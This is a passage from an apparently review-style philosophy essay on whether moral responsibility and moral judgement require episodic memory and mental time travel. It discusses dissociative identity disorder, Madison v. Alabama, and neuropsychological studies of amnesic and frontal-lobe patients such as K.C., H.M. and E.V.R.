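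These questions have come up in court in cases of dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. A patient appears to have more than one personality, and one may remember nothing of what another did. In *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, Matthews (2003) describes the usual defence, which is that the dominant personality could not appreciate that what another personality, or "alter", did was wrong. This defence has worked in some cases and failed in others. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke explain in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, the traditional legal tests, such as whether the accused could appreciate the consequences of an action or conform to the law, don't address this condition. An alter who plans a theft and hides the money seems to pass both tests, even if the personality who later talks to the police knows nothing about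 it.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke would excuse the patient only if she was insane at the time, which typically means delusional, and would otherwise presume that she is responsible. Kennett and Matthews (2002) argue against this position in *Identity, control and responsibility*. They think the patient is a single person with a very serious mental disorder, and that the disorder itself makes her delusional. They also think that if she has its usual features, she lacks the autonomy and self-control that responsibility requires.

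On this account, her excuse has to be that, when she acted, she couldn't draw on commitments and fears that she has at other times. It can't be that she forgot, because then Ines's bicycle accident would excuse Ines too. In *Constructing Persons*, Clark (2003) is less sympathetic and holds that someone with the disorder is no less responsible than a drunkard. The comparison seems unfair in one respect, because most drunkards chose to drink and nobody chooses a dissociative disorder.

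Maiese (2017) takes a middle position in *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility*. She also treats the patient as a single person, one who forms alters to cope with conflicting needs that she can't give up. The disorder erodes the patient's ability to exercise autonomy but leaves the underlying capacity in place, so Maiese calls her "weakly responsible". This fits Kennett and Matthews's later view, that the losses come in degrees, better than it fits their unqualified 2002 conclusion, though a jury must still find a defendant guilty or not guilty.

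Levy (2014) suggests a different way in which poor mental time travel might reduce blame. In *Psychopaths and blame*, he argues that how much blame people deserve depends partly on the content of their intentions. To intend harm to a person, rather than to something that happens to be a person, an offender must understand what persons are and what makes them valuable. Levy thinks that psychopaths' difficulties with mental time travel prevent them from understanding this, so the most they can intend is the kind of harm other people intend when they hurt an animal.

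The argument works only if psychopaths have these difficulties and if someone has to relive his own past to understand that other people have pasts and plans. K.C.'s case makes the second condition doubtful, since he understood quite well what a past and a future are.

### Whether implicit anticipation is enough

Most of what people do involves little or no planning. Marques gives the example of a driver who sees traffic on her usual route, feels a little annoyed and immediately takes the longer way home. She changes route intentionally and is responsible for doing so, but she never pictures herself sitting in the jam. If responsibility always required full mental time travel, people would be responsible for very little of what they do in an ordinary day.

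Marques starts from the theory of John Martin Fischer, partly developed with Mark Ravizza, that responsibility requires *guidance control*. The theory draws on a type of thought experiment due to Harry Frankfurt. A demon is ready to stop a woman from doing anything but B, but she does B of her own accord and the demon never interferes. She couldn't have done otherwise, yet she seems responsible. Fischer therefore looks only at the process that actually produced the act, and sets two conditions:

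- The process must respond moderately well to reasons. The person has to be able to recognise reasons for acting differently, and the same kind of process has to be capable of leading her to act on them. Someone who would change course only at gunpoint doesn't meet this condition.
- The process must be her own. If a neuroscientist secretly steers her brain, it isn't. Fischer thinks that people make such processes their own partly by having certain beliefs about the effects of their actions.

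Neither condition requires remembering the act afterwards. Suppose Ines would have stayed with the children if Marco had rung her in tears. Then she was responding to reasons that Saturday, and a bicycle accident a week later can't change this.

Marques thinks that both conditions do involve foresight, but of a rudimentary kind that Philip Gerrans and David Sander call implicit prospection. Information from past experience gives a person a feeling for or against an option without her having to picture anything. Part of their evidence is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks, some of them bad bets. After some practice, the electrical conductance of players' skin changes before they choose, and they pick the better decks before they can say which are better. Gerrans and Sander also point to people who can't consciously recognise faces but still seem to react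 emotionally to familiar ones. According to Marques, feelings like these help the driver respond to reasons and make a plan feel like the driver's own.

Marques says she is only explaining how human beings meet Fischer's two conditions, not adding another. But she also writes that some form of prospection helps produce the action whenever a person has guidance control, and that someone who doesn't simulate her future, even implicitly, doesn't own her plan and isn't responsible for acting on it. That amounts to a third condition, at least for human beings. Her claim about ownership is the least secure. Fischer's requirement concerns beliefs, and Marques adds a feeling of ownership that she takes from Gerrans and Kennett. K.C. may well have lacked that feeling, but he presumably believed that a cup would break if he dropped it.

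Even if Marques is right, her argument gives little reason to think that moral agents need mental time travel in the strict sense. The driver doesn't call up her annoyance and explore it, or picture herself in it. Her annoyance may not even involve foresight. A gambler who keeps losing on one deck could come to dread it through conditioning, as a dog comes to dread the vet's car park, without simulating the next card. A patient could lose mental time travel and keep such reactions.

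A person can therefore have capacity when acting but no memory of the act when blamed, or remember the act but have lacked capacity at the time. A man who attacks his neighbour under the delusion that the neighbour is an assassin may remember every blow and still have an excuse. Ines has no excuse, even though she remembers nothing. Courts consider capacity when they hear an insanity defence, as legislators do when they set an age of criminal responsibility. Memory at the time of blame matters for other reasons. For example, an accused person who has forgotten everything may be unable to help her lawyer and may find it hard to feel remorse.

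### Stories, debts and promises

Hardt thinks philosophers have focused on too narrow an ability. In her view, mental time travel is one form of a more basic ability, understanding stories. To understand a story is to put events together in an order that makes sense and to feel them as they unfold, so that by the end one has a sense of what the whole story means. People do this with novels and news reports in which they don't appear, whereas in mental time travel one of the characters is explicitly oneself.

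One of Hardt's examples is a woman who remembers a documentary about refugees and gives money to a friend who is going to help them. The woman isn't thinking about her own life, but she still acts for a reason. Hardt counts her as an agent because she could check whether the story was true and change her mind.

This would help the Ines who can't relive her past and relies on a diary. She can't picture herself at Marco's door, but perhaps she can follow the story of a man who misses an exam because nobody came to look after his children, and that may move her to go. Hardt concedes that long-term planning takes more than this, because planners have to see themselves as the ones who will act when the time comes. She thinks they can do this by considering their roles and duties, without examining their own states of mind.

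We can't tell from K.C.'s case which ability is more basic, because he had lost the details of fairy tales as well as his own past. Hardt's account doesn't help a person who has only bare facts to go on, because she thinks a sequence of events without feeling isn't yet a story.

If knowing the facts is so often enough, why do people remember particular events at all? The psychologists Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra have proposed that episodic memory mainly serves communication about the past, and in particular helps people settle who owes what to whom. Promises and injuries often leave no trace that anyone can inspect later. If Ines (before the accident) says she only offered to try, and Marco says she gave her word, each has to support a claim about what happened, and "I was there, you were putting your coat on" is more convincing than "I just know".

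Mahr and Csibra concluded that imagining the future is unlikely to be a central function of episodic memory. Benoit, Berkers and Paulus (2018) dispute this in *An adaptive function of mental time travel*, arguing that people feel the emotions of events they remember or imagine, and that these emotions can motivate farsighted decisions. If they are right, episodic memory helps Ines both to keep her promise and to argue about it afterwards.

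Episodic memory could easily serve both functions, and neither proposal makes it a condition of responsibility. On Mahr and Csibra's proposal, a group can settle its debts only if somebody remembers what happened, but that person needn't be the debtor, since Marco's memory of the promise is enough for him and the debtor.

### Madison v. Alabama

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985 during a domestic dispute, and an Alabama court sentenced him to death. He was still on death row three decades later when a series of strokes left him with vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing, and his lawyers argued that Alabama therefore couldn't execute him. The US Supreme Court considered this argument in *Madison v. Alabama* (2019).

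The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In 1986 the Court ruled that this forbids executing prisoners who have lost their sanity since they were sentenced. In 2007 it explained that the test is whether the prisoner is capable of a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to execute him. In *Madison*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of five that this test is about "understanding, not memory".

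Kagan considered someone who cannot remember her crime at all but otherwise thinks clearly, and she stipulated that the amnesia is genuine. Locke let courts punish people who forget their crimes because courts can't tell whether the forgetting is faked, and that reason doesn't apply here. The Court held that a state may still execute such a person. Kagan pointed out that people can understand the American Civil War although nobody now alive remembers it. Similarly, someone who has forgotten her first day at school can still follow her mother's account of how she hit a classmate and had to go home.

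The Court also went back to its reasons for sparing the insane, which were that executing a prisoner who can't grasp the community's judgement on him has no retributive value and "offends humanity". But a prisoner who has only forgotten his crime can still grasp that judgement, and the Court thought executing him must offend humanity much less.

Memory loss can still count if it combines with other problems to prevent understanding. A prisoner who can't retain new memories may forget the crime and the sentence soon after each explanation, and other mental deficits may stop him from understanding the explanation at all. The Court added that dementia can prevent understanding just as delusions can, and that judges must consider the effect rather than the diagnosis.

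Experts disagreed about how well Madison understood his punishment. One psychologist reported that he understood execution in the abstract but not Alabama's reasons for seeking his, while another found that he could discuss his case accurately. According to Psychiatric News' *Court Directs Alabama to Reconsider Competency of Defendant With Dementia*, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association told the Court that his deficits interfered with his understanding of the punishment and its connection to his crime. The justices did not decide whether he was competent to be executed. They sent the case back because the Alabama court might have wrongly assumed that only delusions could make a prisoner incompetent.

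By the time of the hearing, Madison's own lawyer had conceded that forgetting the crime wasn't enough, so nobody argued Locke's side. Three justices dissented, mainly because they objected to this change of argument, but they too thought the claim about memory would probably have failed. The ruling also concerns only when a state may carry out a sentence. The Court took for granted that Madison was guilty of murder in 1985. Someone could accept the ruling and still think that a man who can't remember his crime deserves a milder punishment, or that nobody should be on death row.

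The Court's distinction would have separated crimes K.C. committed before his motorcycle accident from those he committed after it. He couldn't have relived either kind, so the difference would have depended entirely on what he could know. He might still have known about an earlier crime as a fact, as he knew about other important events in his life, and he could have understood why people held it against him. He would probably soon have forgotten even the fact of a later crime, and every explanation of his punishment would have been new to him.

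## Moral judgement after damage to memory and to the frontal lobes

Gerrans and Kennett now say they would be content with a claim about real human beings, which a single patient could refute. The evidence comes mostly from people with damage to the hippocampus, as K.C. had, or to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps feelings guide decisions. People with this frontal damage usually remember their lives much better than people with hippocampal damage, but many make disastrous choices.

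### One patient is enough

In a 2012 paper on amnesia and selfhood, Carl Craver described how to test what he calls an episodic necessity hypothesis, the claim that nobody can have a certain capacity without episodic memory. A researcher specifies the capacity exactly, then looks for someone with episodic amnesia who has it. If there is one such person, the hypothesis is false.

The hard part is stating exactly which capacity people with amnesia are supposed to lack. Almost no result could refute the claim that they can't be agents, because its defenders can always reply that agency is something more than whatever the patient managed to do. The claim that they can't care about a reward they will get in six months is much easier to refute. Craver complained to WashU that many claims about amnesia sound empirical but have not been tested. "Have you actually tested what they know about time?"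 he asks.

The method can show that a capacity survives the loss of episodic memory, but not that it depends on episodic memory, because other brain damage may explain a patient's failure. Patients injured as adults also cannot show whether people need episodic memory to acquire a capacity.

### Money now or more money later

An agent who plans has to give some weight to her own future. Psychologists measure this by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Nearly everybody "discounts", meaning that a reward is worth less to them the longer they have to wait for it, but someone who cared only about the present would always take the immediate money. In 2012 Donna Kwan, Craver and colleagues reported that K.C. discounted future rewards at a normal rate, even though he couldn't picture the next day.

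*Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* compares people with amnesia with 20 healthy controls. When they chose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, the two groups were indistinguishable. In another version, the experimenters first mentioned a personal event that would happen around the time of the later payment, such as a holiday. Cues like this tend to make healthy people more patient, and the usual explanation is that they imagine the event. But the cues also changed the choices of people who couldn't imagine it. Perhaps knowing that the holiday is coming and will cost money is enough to affect the choice.

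Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2016), in *Using future thinking to reduce temporal discounting*, are more cautious. They cite earlier evidence that people do need the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, for decisions that draw on imagining particular future events. In their own experiments, people listed things they would buy with the later payment and then made their choices. This made healthy people more patient but, oddly, made people with amnesia less patient. When the list stayed in view while they chose, both groups became more patient. Without it, the people with amnesia had probably lost track of the fact that the purchases belonged to the future. The Ines who can't relive her past is in much the same position, since her diary can guide her as long as it is open in front of her.

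So people can value their future without being able to imagine it, though imagining it or reading a reminder may change what they choose. The money in such studies is often hypothetical, and K.C. had no need to save because other people looked after him.

Risky choices are harder to interpret. Many people with hippocampal damage never come to prefer the good decks in the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Marques cites as evidence that feelings can guide people without any imagined scene. They may be reckless because they can't imagine losing, but *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, by Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, reports no recklessness in one person with episodic amnesia. Another possible explanation, a simpler one, is that players have to learn which decks are bad over many turns, and people with amnesia forget the turns. But if players need the hippocampus to learn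 the game, the game is poor evidence that the feelings Marques describes survive amnesia.

### Whether people with amnesia can judge moral dilemmas

Psychologists usually test moral judgement with hypothetical dilemmas. In one, you are the captain of a submarine trapped under an iceberg. There isn't enough oxygen for the whole crew to reach the surface, and one man is dying of his wounds. Would you shoot him so that the others can live? Researchers call "yes" the utilitarian answer, because it produces the most welfare overall, and "no" the deontological answer, because it follows a rule against harming people even when breaking it would do more good.

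Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, gave a set of these dilemmas to people with hippocampal damage who had lost much of their ability to imagine past and future events. The patients still made moral judgements. Healthy people tend to refuse the harmful act more often when they vividly imagine themselves in the situation than when they consider it from a distance. The patients showed the same difference, which should have disappeared if episodic memory and foresight caused it. On Craver's method, these results refute the hypothesis that people need mental time travel to make moral judgements, at least if answering such questions counts as making them.

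In the same year, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues reported a result that looks quite different in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016). They compared five men aged 27 to 70, whose hippocampi had shrunk after brain inflammation, with 11 healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Each man read 50 short stories on a screen and answered a question about each that began "Would you...". Some stories had no moral content, such as one about which way to steer a turnip harvester. "Impersonal" stories involved milder or less direct wrongs, such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet. "Personal" stories involved close-up, upsetting acts. Eight of these were easy, such as whether to leave an injured man at the roadside to protect your car's leather seats. The other 13 were hard, and most were about whether to kill one person to save others.

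| Type of story | Patients who said yes (average) | Controls who said yes (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No moral content | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, easy | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, hard | 33.8% | 65.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it is large. On average, patients approved four or five of the 13 hard acts, and controls approved eight or nine. Most patients later explained that they had followed a gut feeling against harming anybody and hadn't pictured the scenes in particular detail. The controls had also felt how terrible it would be to kill someone, but then thought about the people they would save. Many said they had pictured the hard cases vividly.

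McCormick and colleagues conclude that healthy people get past their first revulsion by imagining the surviving crew as well as the dead sailor, while someone who can't do this is left with the revulsion.

This explanation has difficulties. As the paper acknowledges, other research suggests that visualising a dilemma makes healthy people less willing to do the harm, so one might expect patients who visualise less to approve of more killing. The explanation and that research could both be right if it matters whether people picture the victim or the survivors. The measurements of emotion are also less helpful than they seem. The patients' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was higher than the controls' when they considered killing someone, but it was also higher when they considered harvesting turnips. They may have found the whole session stressful.

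McCormick and colleagues say that the controls also typically built up a theory during the task about when a sacrifice is excusable, for example when the victim is a fatally wounded soldier. This requires remembering one's answers to the earlier stories. The patients, who had poor memories for recent events, judged each story separately. They might have been unable to build a theory because they had forgotten the submarine story by the time they reached the next sacrifice, rather than because they couldn't imagine the submarine's crew.

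These men had also kept some capacity for mental time travel. Their left hippocampi were on average about 17% smaller than the controls', and their right about 12% smaller, whereas K.C. had lost most of both. They gave about two thirds as many episodic details as a comparison group in an interview about their lives. If they had judged every dilemma exactly as the controls did, a defender of the diachronicity constraint could have replied that they had enough memory left to satisfy it.

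### Why the studies disagree

McCormick and colleagues suggest two reasons why Craver's group didn't find the same reluctance to sacrifice. First, Craver's group asked what is morally acceptable, which may be a less emotional question than "would you kill the injured crew member?" Second, Craver's patients may also have had damage to the amygdala, a structure next to the hippocampus that is important for emotion.

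Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tested the first suggestion. They asked people with amnesia and healthy controls whether harmful acts were morally acceptable, wording the question personally in one condition and abstractly in the other. They expected the two groups to differ only on the personal question, because only that question should make people simulate the event. But the wording made no difference to either group. The patients were less willing than the controls to approve the harmful acts in both conditions, and they rated the acts as more emotionally intense.

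This supports the earlier finding of reluctance, and because these questions were about acceptability, the reluctance can't be only a difference in how patients predict their own behaviour. It fits less well with Craver's result, in which imagining themselves in the scene did influence the patients. Verfaellie and colleagues conclude that people need episodic processes to evaluate an action's consequences in advance. That seems too strong in general, since people with amnesia can choose to wait for money, but it may hold when a strong feeling favours the opposite choice.

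One of their patients, whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides, was not unusually reluctant. That fits the second suggestion, that people refuse the sacrifice because of an emotional reaction and that damage to the amygdala weakens this reaction. K.C.'s amygdala was damaged too, more on the left than on the right, according to *Memory as Social Glue*, a paper about friendship in people with amnesia. So if K.C. judged dilemmas normally, the effects of two kinds of damage may have cancelled out.

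But that explanation is incomplete. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) tested five people with damage confined to one part of the amygdala, who refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. They were at least as reluctant as the people with amnesia, although their hippocampi were intact, so this refusal isn't a distinctive sign of lost memory. Van Honk and colleagues think that people need this part of the amygdala to judge an act by its outcome. Perhaps damage to the whole amygdala removes the emotional reaction, while damage to this part leaves the reaction in place and removes what usually competes with it. That is a guess, based on five patients in one study and a single exception in another.

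Even if amnesia does make people more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several, they are still making moral judgements, though different ones. Plenty of moral philosophers would refuse all 13 sacrifices, and nobody concludes that they aren't moral agents. The patients also agreed to about half of the impersonal acts, as the controls did, and told the easy cases from the hard ones.

Gerrans and Kennett can better reply that they never thought a gut reaction was enough for a moral judgement, and that the patients themselves report only gut reactions. If so, the patients are examples of the simple sentimentalism that Gerrans and Kennett reject, and only the controls, who offered theories about wounded soldiers, are making moral judgements. But many healthy people who refuse to push a man off a bridge can't say much more than that it feels wrong, so Gerrans and Kennett would have to deny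 that these people are making moral judgements too. The reply also depends on a prior view of what a moral judgement is, which experiments on dilemmas can't supply.

### Patients with frontal damage

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seem to make the opposite choice. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave the original version of the 50 stories to six such patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients rejected all the easy personal acts, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. On the hard ones, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients. The six patients answered the impersonal and non-moral stories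 normally.

Koenigs and colleagues think these patients know as well as anyone that it's wrong to harm people and good to save as many as possible. When these rules conflict, most people feel a strong aversion to doing the harm themselves, but these patients feel little of it, so they choose whatever saves the most people. Koenigs and colleagues explicitly deny that the damage causes a general loss of moral judgement.

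McCormick and colleagues compared their five patients directly with these six. The men with hippocampal damage had approved 33.8% of the hard acts, and the frontal patients 70.5%. The difference is striking, but its interpretation depends heavily on which healthy people are used for comparison. McCormick's controls approved 65.0%, so the frontal patients, who stood out against their own controls in Iowa, would hardly have stood out among healthy British men. The frontal patients also varied widely. It is safer to say that the hippocampal patients approved fewer of the hard acts than their own controls did, and the frontal patients approved more than theirs.

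Even that much is a problem for the view that mental time travel drives moral judgement. Frontal damage also affects mental time travel. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reports that people with ventromedial prefrontal damage can often describe a single remembered moment in as much detail as healthy people, but have trouble describing how a whole event unfolded and imagining scenes. If both groups of patients have trouble with mental time travel but make opposite judgements, something else must explain the difference, and emotion is the obvious candidate. McCormick and colleagues prefer the explanation that both groups find it hard to picture the consequences, and the frontal patients have also lost the revulsion.

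Gerrans and Kennett's later account might accommodate this, because dynamic evaluation requires both imagined futures and feelings about them, and a patient could lose either. Patients with frontal damage do discount future rewards steeply, as people might if they felt nothing about the futures they imagined. But then the theory relies in good part on feeling, and it becomes less clear that moral judgement depends on mental time travel as such.

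Frontal damage also affects how people judge failed attempts to harm. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked patients about such attempts, for example when someone puts sugar in a friend's coffee, thinking it is poison. The patients thought these attempts more permissible than other people did. Thinking about a failed poisoning doesn't require memory of one's own life, so this looks like a problem with reacting to intentions rather than with mental time travel.

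The dispute between Gerrans and Kennett and their critics depends partly on whether patients can judge other people. *Detestable or marvelous?* reports an experiment in which patients rated the moral character of strangers, learned that these strangers had done good, bad or neutral things, and then rated them again. Patients with frontal damage changed their ratings least, those with hippocampal damage changed them most, and those with damage elsewhere fell in between. The patients with hippocampal damage clearly understood that a terrible act suggests a bad character, and if anything they gave it too much weight. A poor memory may make it harder to put one bad act in context.

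The largest samples come from studies of dementia. Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory early, while frontotemporal dementia often changes feelings and behaviour first. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review from 2026, includes a study that compared 26 people with each disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew the moral norms and could make impersonal judgements, but only the people with frontotemporal dementia had particular difficulty with quick, emotional judgements. In another study in the review, eight people with Alzheimer's disease did fairly well in a test of social understanding. Moral judgement therefore doesn't seem to be lost when memory starts to fail. However, these studies aren't a clean test of episodic amnesia, because both diseases eventually damage much of the brain and people in the early stages of Alzheimer's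 still have many of their memories.

"Utilitarian" answers are also a poor measure of moral health or sickness. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* points out that the standard explanation is odd. Utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone's happiness, yet researchers attribute patients' utilitarian answers to reduced concern for others. Someone might agree to shoot the sailor out of concern for the crew or out of indifference to the sailor, and a button press doesn't show which.

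### E.V.R., Stuss's patient and H.M.

Philosophers in this dispute have relied more on a few individuals than on group studies, and each side can describe those individuals' lives in its own way.

E.V.R. was a successful accountant with a family when, in his mid-thirties, surgeons removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985. After the operation, E.V.R. entered a foolish business partnership and went bankrupt, couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing the menus and seating plans. Yet he was highly intelligent and reasoned well about hypothetical moral problems. After listing the options in one set of social problems, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

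Gerrans and Kennett take E.V.R. to show that knowing moral rules is not enough for moral agency. He could tell a psychologist what people ought to do, but they think his agency had broken down because he couldn't draw on his past and future when making his own decisions. Their critics can cite the same interviews to argue that he was still making moral judgements and was just bad at running his life. Adina Roskies, one of the externalists, used frontal patients in this way, as evidence that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

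The second reading is better supported. E.V.R. wasn't amnesic, and he also had trouble choosing restaurants, so his difficulty seems to have been with decisions in general. The case might still show that he was less than a full moral agent, but that would give little support to a claim about memory unless one already assumes that he couldn't decide because he couldn't travel mentally in time.

The neuropsychologist Donald Stuss described a woman with frontal damage who wanted to go back to work. When she sat in her supervisor's chair and considered her own case, she judged that she shouldn't return. When she went back to her own chair, she again thought she was ready.

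Of the three cases, this one best supports Gerrans and Kennett. The woman had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion from them, but as long as she was thinking as herself, she didn't treat them as facts about her. She seems to have lacked the sense of ownership that Gerrans and Kennett call autonoetic. But patients with frontal damage quite often fail to recognise their own disabilities, and this could be a problem with self-assessment that has nothing to do with reliving the past. Moving to another chair can't have restored a lost memory. Whether she was fit for work also isn't a moral question, and in her own chair she did make a judgement about herself, though a wrong one.

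H.M. (Henry Molaison) is the opposite kind of case. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he couldn't learn to recognise the people looking after him or find the way to his bathroom. Fileva and Tresan count him as a moral agent. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, reported that he often said he hoped that what scientists learned from him would help other people. He seems to have had this moral reason for taking part in research without remembering the research.

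A defender of Gerrans and Kennett could reply that this was a habit of speech. H.M. was 27 when he had the operation, so he had already acquired his moral outlook and could still voice it, just as K.C. could still play the piano. He also lived under other people's care and seldom had to keep a promise or carry out a plan. It is also uncertain how much of his early life he could relive. Researchers first thought that patients like him kept their old memories. Most now believe that vivid recall of the distant past is impaired too, but some disagree.

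The habit reply is weaker than it seems, because most healthy adults also rely on moral habits they learned long ago. If a habit of concern for others can survive decades of amnesia, people may not need mental time travel to keep it. The lack of opportunity is a more serious difficulty, because a man whom other people remind of everything can't easily show whether he would have kept his word without them.

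### Guilt, shame and pride

Besides making judgements, moral agents feel guilty about what they have done, ashamed of how they look to others, and proud of behaving well. Each of these emotions involves a thought about oneself, so if people had to relive an act to feel that it was theirs, amnesia should remove much of their guilt and pride.

Memory isn't enough for guilt. A clinical neuropsychologist used interviews and family reports to rate the guilt, embarrassment and empathy that the six frontal patients tested by Koenigs and colleagues showed in daily life. Guilt was severely impaired in five patients and mildly impaired in the sixth, although four of the six had normal scores on a standard memory test.

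It is harder to say whether memory is necessary, because few studies have directly tested guilt, shame and pride in people with amnesia. The limited evidence suggests that emotion survives and may even get stronger. Relatives of the five men studied by McCormick and colleagues said the men had become more easily overwhelmed, more dependent and more withdrawn. The men themselves mostly said they were more emotional and more nervous around people. Nervousness about what others think isn't the same as shame, but it would be strange in someone who had no sense of himself. K.C. changed differently. He had been outgoing and liked thrills before his accident, but *Memory as Social Glue* describes him afterwards as a polite and friendly man who rarely started a conversation.

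Some feelings outlast the memory of what caused them. In 2010 Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed sad film clips to people with hippocampal damage, who still felt sad after they had forgotten the clips. Guilt that lasted in this way would be of little use. If a man with amnesia insults his sister at breakfast and has forgotten it by lunch, he may still feel bad, but he doesn't know that he owes anyone an apology. If his sister tells him what he said, nothing in the evidence suggests that he couldn't feel guilty and apologise sincerely. But he depends on her to tell him, and if he is as forgetful as K.C., she may have to tell him again later that day.

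## Whether the past and future must be felt or only known

The man who insulted his sister at breakfast can learn at lunch what he did, but he can't relive doing it. Gerrans and Kennett think a person who has only this kind of knowledge about himself isn't a full moral agent. Their critics think correct beliefs about his past and future may be enough.

The wording of Gerrans and Kennett's 2010 paper sometimes blurs this difference. In the abstract, for example, they equate conceiving of oneself as extended in time with being able "to inhabit, in both memory and imagination, an autobiographical past and future".

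"Feeling" the past is ambiguous too. When Ines remembers making her promise to Marco, she sees and hears the scene again, feels something about it, and senses that it happened to her. Imagery, emotion and this sense of ownership normally occur together, but some people have one without another, so we can ask which of them a moral agent needs.

### Emotions that work over time

Gerrans and Kennett originally objected to sentimentalists that a feeling lasts only a moment and so can't explain how people plan and keep commitments. Zarpentine replied that they had overlooked how emotional mechanisms work over time. For example, suppose Ines once let a friend down and felt awful about it for weeks. The thought of letting Marco down may now make her uneasy before she has worked out why. Her past causes this unease, which steers her away from a possible future, but she doesn't have to relive the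 past or picture the future. If emotions can do this, sentimentalists can explain how moral judgement is connected with agency without adding mental time travel to their theory.

In their 2017 answer, Gerrans and Kennett gave feeling a much larger role through dynamic evaluation, a term that Vicentini de Medeiros attributes to Zarpentine. In a passage Marques quotes, they distinguish it from simulating only the sensory side of a future experience, such as the view from a mountaintop or the taste of taro. Dynamic evaluation adds the emotional responses that help a person decide. Marques compares thinking about a friend's planned trip to Patagonia with thinking about one's own. A person might know both itineraries equally well, but she imagines herself on only one of the trips, and this inclines her to go.

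The answer brings Gerrans and Kennett closer to a view they had rejected. Antonio Damasio attributed E.V.R.'s indecision to the number of options in real life, which are far more than in a laboratory puzzle and too many to compare by reasoning alone. Most people rely on some options feeling better than others, and for E.V.R. none did. In 2010 Gerrans and Kennett objected that this leaves out the autobiographical setting in which people make choices and stick to them. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* calls the objection question-begging because it assumes that choices need such a setting, which was the point in dispute. Gerrans and Kennett now also emphasize feelings about options, and they differ from Damasio and Zarpentine only in thinking that the feelings have to attach to imagined episodes. Ines's unease about letting Marco down doesn't attach to any episode she imagines, yet it might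 keep her at home on Saturday as effectively as a vivid picture of him at the door.

Gerrans and Kennett treat the loss of agency as a matter of degree, since people who can't sample the future emotionally have "less of a self to project". This makes sense for brain damage, which is rarely total. But it suggests that healthy people with faint memories and weak imaginations should be slightly worse agents than people with vivid ones, which is much less plausible. Gerrans and Kennett could avoid this by saying that agency needs only a minimum that nearly all healthy people have. They would then have to say roughly where the minimum is, and whether it is a minimum of imagery, emotion or ownership.

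### The judge who wakes up in Malaysia

In 2019 Gerrans and Kennett chose ownership, and illustrated it with an imaginary judge who has episodic amnesia. She keeps her legal knowledge and her ability to reason. She can't remember the cases she has decided, but if a similar one comes before her, she weighs the arguments again and reaches the correct decision, so her rulings are consistent over the years. They accept that many people would call her a competent judge.

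Then she has to decide whether to divorce, where to retire and what to do with her savings. She has all the relevant facts. One morning she wakes up in Malaysia and asks why she is there and where her family are. Somebody explains that she decided to get divorced, gave her money to her children and moved overseas. She understands the explanation, but she has no sense that the decision was hers, and it "might as well have been made by someone else". Gerrans and Kennett ask whether she is a full moral agent.

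The courtroom half of the story supports their critics, since it describes someone who applies principles consistently for years without remembering doing so. The Malaysian half does suggest that something has gone badly wrong, but it is less clear that the missing feeling is the problem, because the judge doesn't even know she is divorced until somebody explains. In court she has the file in front of her. If she had a file on her own life by the bed, with her reasons for the divorce in her own handwriting, she would wake up much less lost. A cleaner example would be a woman who has known all along that she chose to move, and why, but has never felt that she chose it.

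Another difference between the two halves favours Gerrans and Kennett. Any competent judge should decide a legal case the same way, so it hardly matters who decided it last time. Whether to leave a marriage depends on what this particular woman wants, so when she hears that she chose to leave, she can't simply check that decision against the law, as a judge could.

She can still ask whether, given what she knows about the marriage, she would make the same choice now. If she would, she can accept the decision as her own. If she wouldn't, she has a reason to ring her former husband. Either way, she takes responsibility for the decision, although she has no feeling of having made it. Most people have to do this occasionally. A man of 60 may not remember choosing his pension scheme at 25, but it was his choice, and he can decide whether to keep paying in. Gerrans and Kennett can answer that he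 remembers many of his other choices, and that a person with no sense of having made any of them is in a much worse position. That seems right about how she would feel, but it doesn't show that she couldn't act on moral reasons.

H.M. apparently made moral judgements about himself without recent memories to draw on. Suzanne Corkin, quoted in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, reports that he had once dreamed of being a neurosurgeon. He explained that he couldn't be one because blood might spurt onto his glasses and make him miss his target and harm the patient. He may have worked this out before his operation and gone on repeating it, so his explanation isn't strong evidence that he could form new judgements of this kind.

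The example of the judge relies on the reader's intuition, as Gerrans and Kennett more or less admit. They note that an externalist would presumably count the judge as a full moral agent. They propose to adjust their moral theory and their verdicts about cases until they fit together, without deciding in advance whether patients like H.M. are moral agents.

### A man whose memories did not feel like his own

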